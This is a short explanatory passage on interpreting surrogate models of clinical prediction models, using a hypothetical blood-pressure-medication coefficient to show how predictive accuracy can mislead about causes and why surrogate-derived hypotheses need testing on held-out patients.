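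A coefficient can also be accurate for prediction but misleading about causes. Han and colleagues' cardiovascular prompts state whether the patient takes medicine for high blood pressure. Suppose that taking it adds 3 points to a model's estimate of the risk. The increase could be accurate, because people who take the medicine have usually had high blood pressure for years. But the medicine itself lowers the risk, and a doctor who read the coefficient as a causal effect would stop the treatment. The surrogate may also fail to capture the model's causal reasoning, since the model might well predict a higher risk when asked what would happen if the patient stopped the medicine.

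Han and colleagues suggest that surrogates of models trained on clinical records could provide new hypotheses by revealing patterns that the medical literature has not described. This is a reasonable use if researchers then test each hypothesis on patients whose records were not in the training data. Otherwise the test might only detect whatever produced the original pattern, including the habits of the doctors and laboratories that wrote the records.
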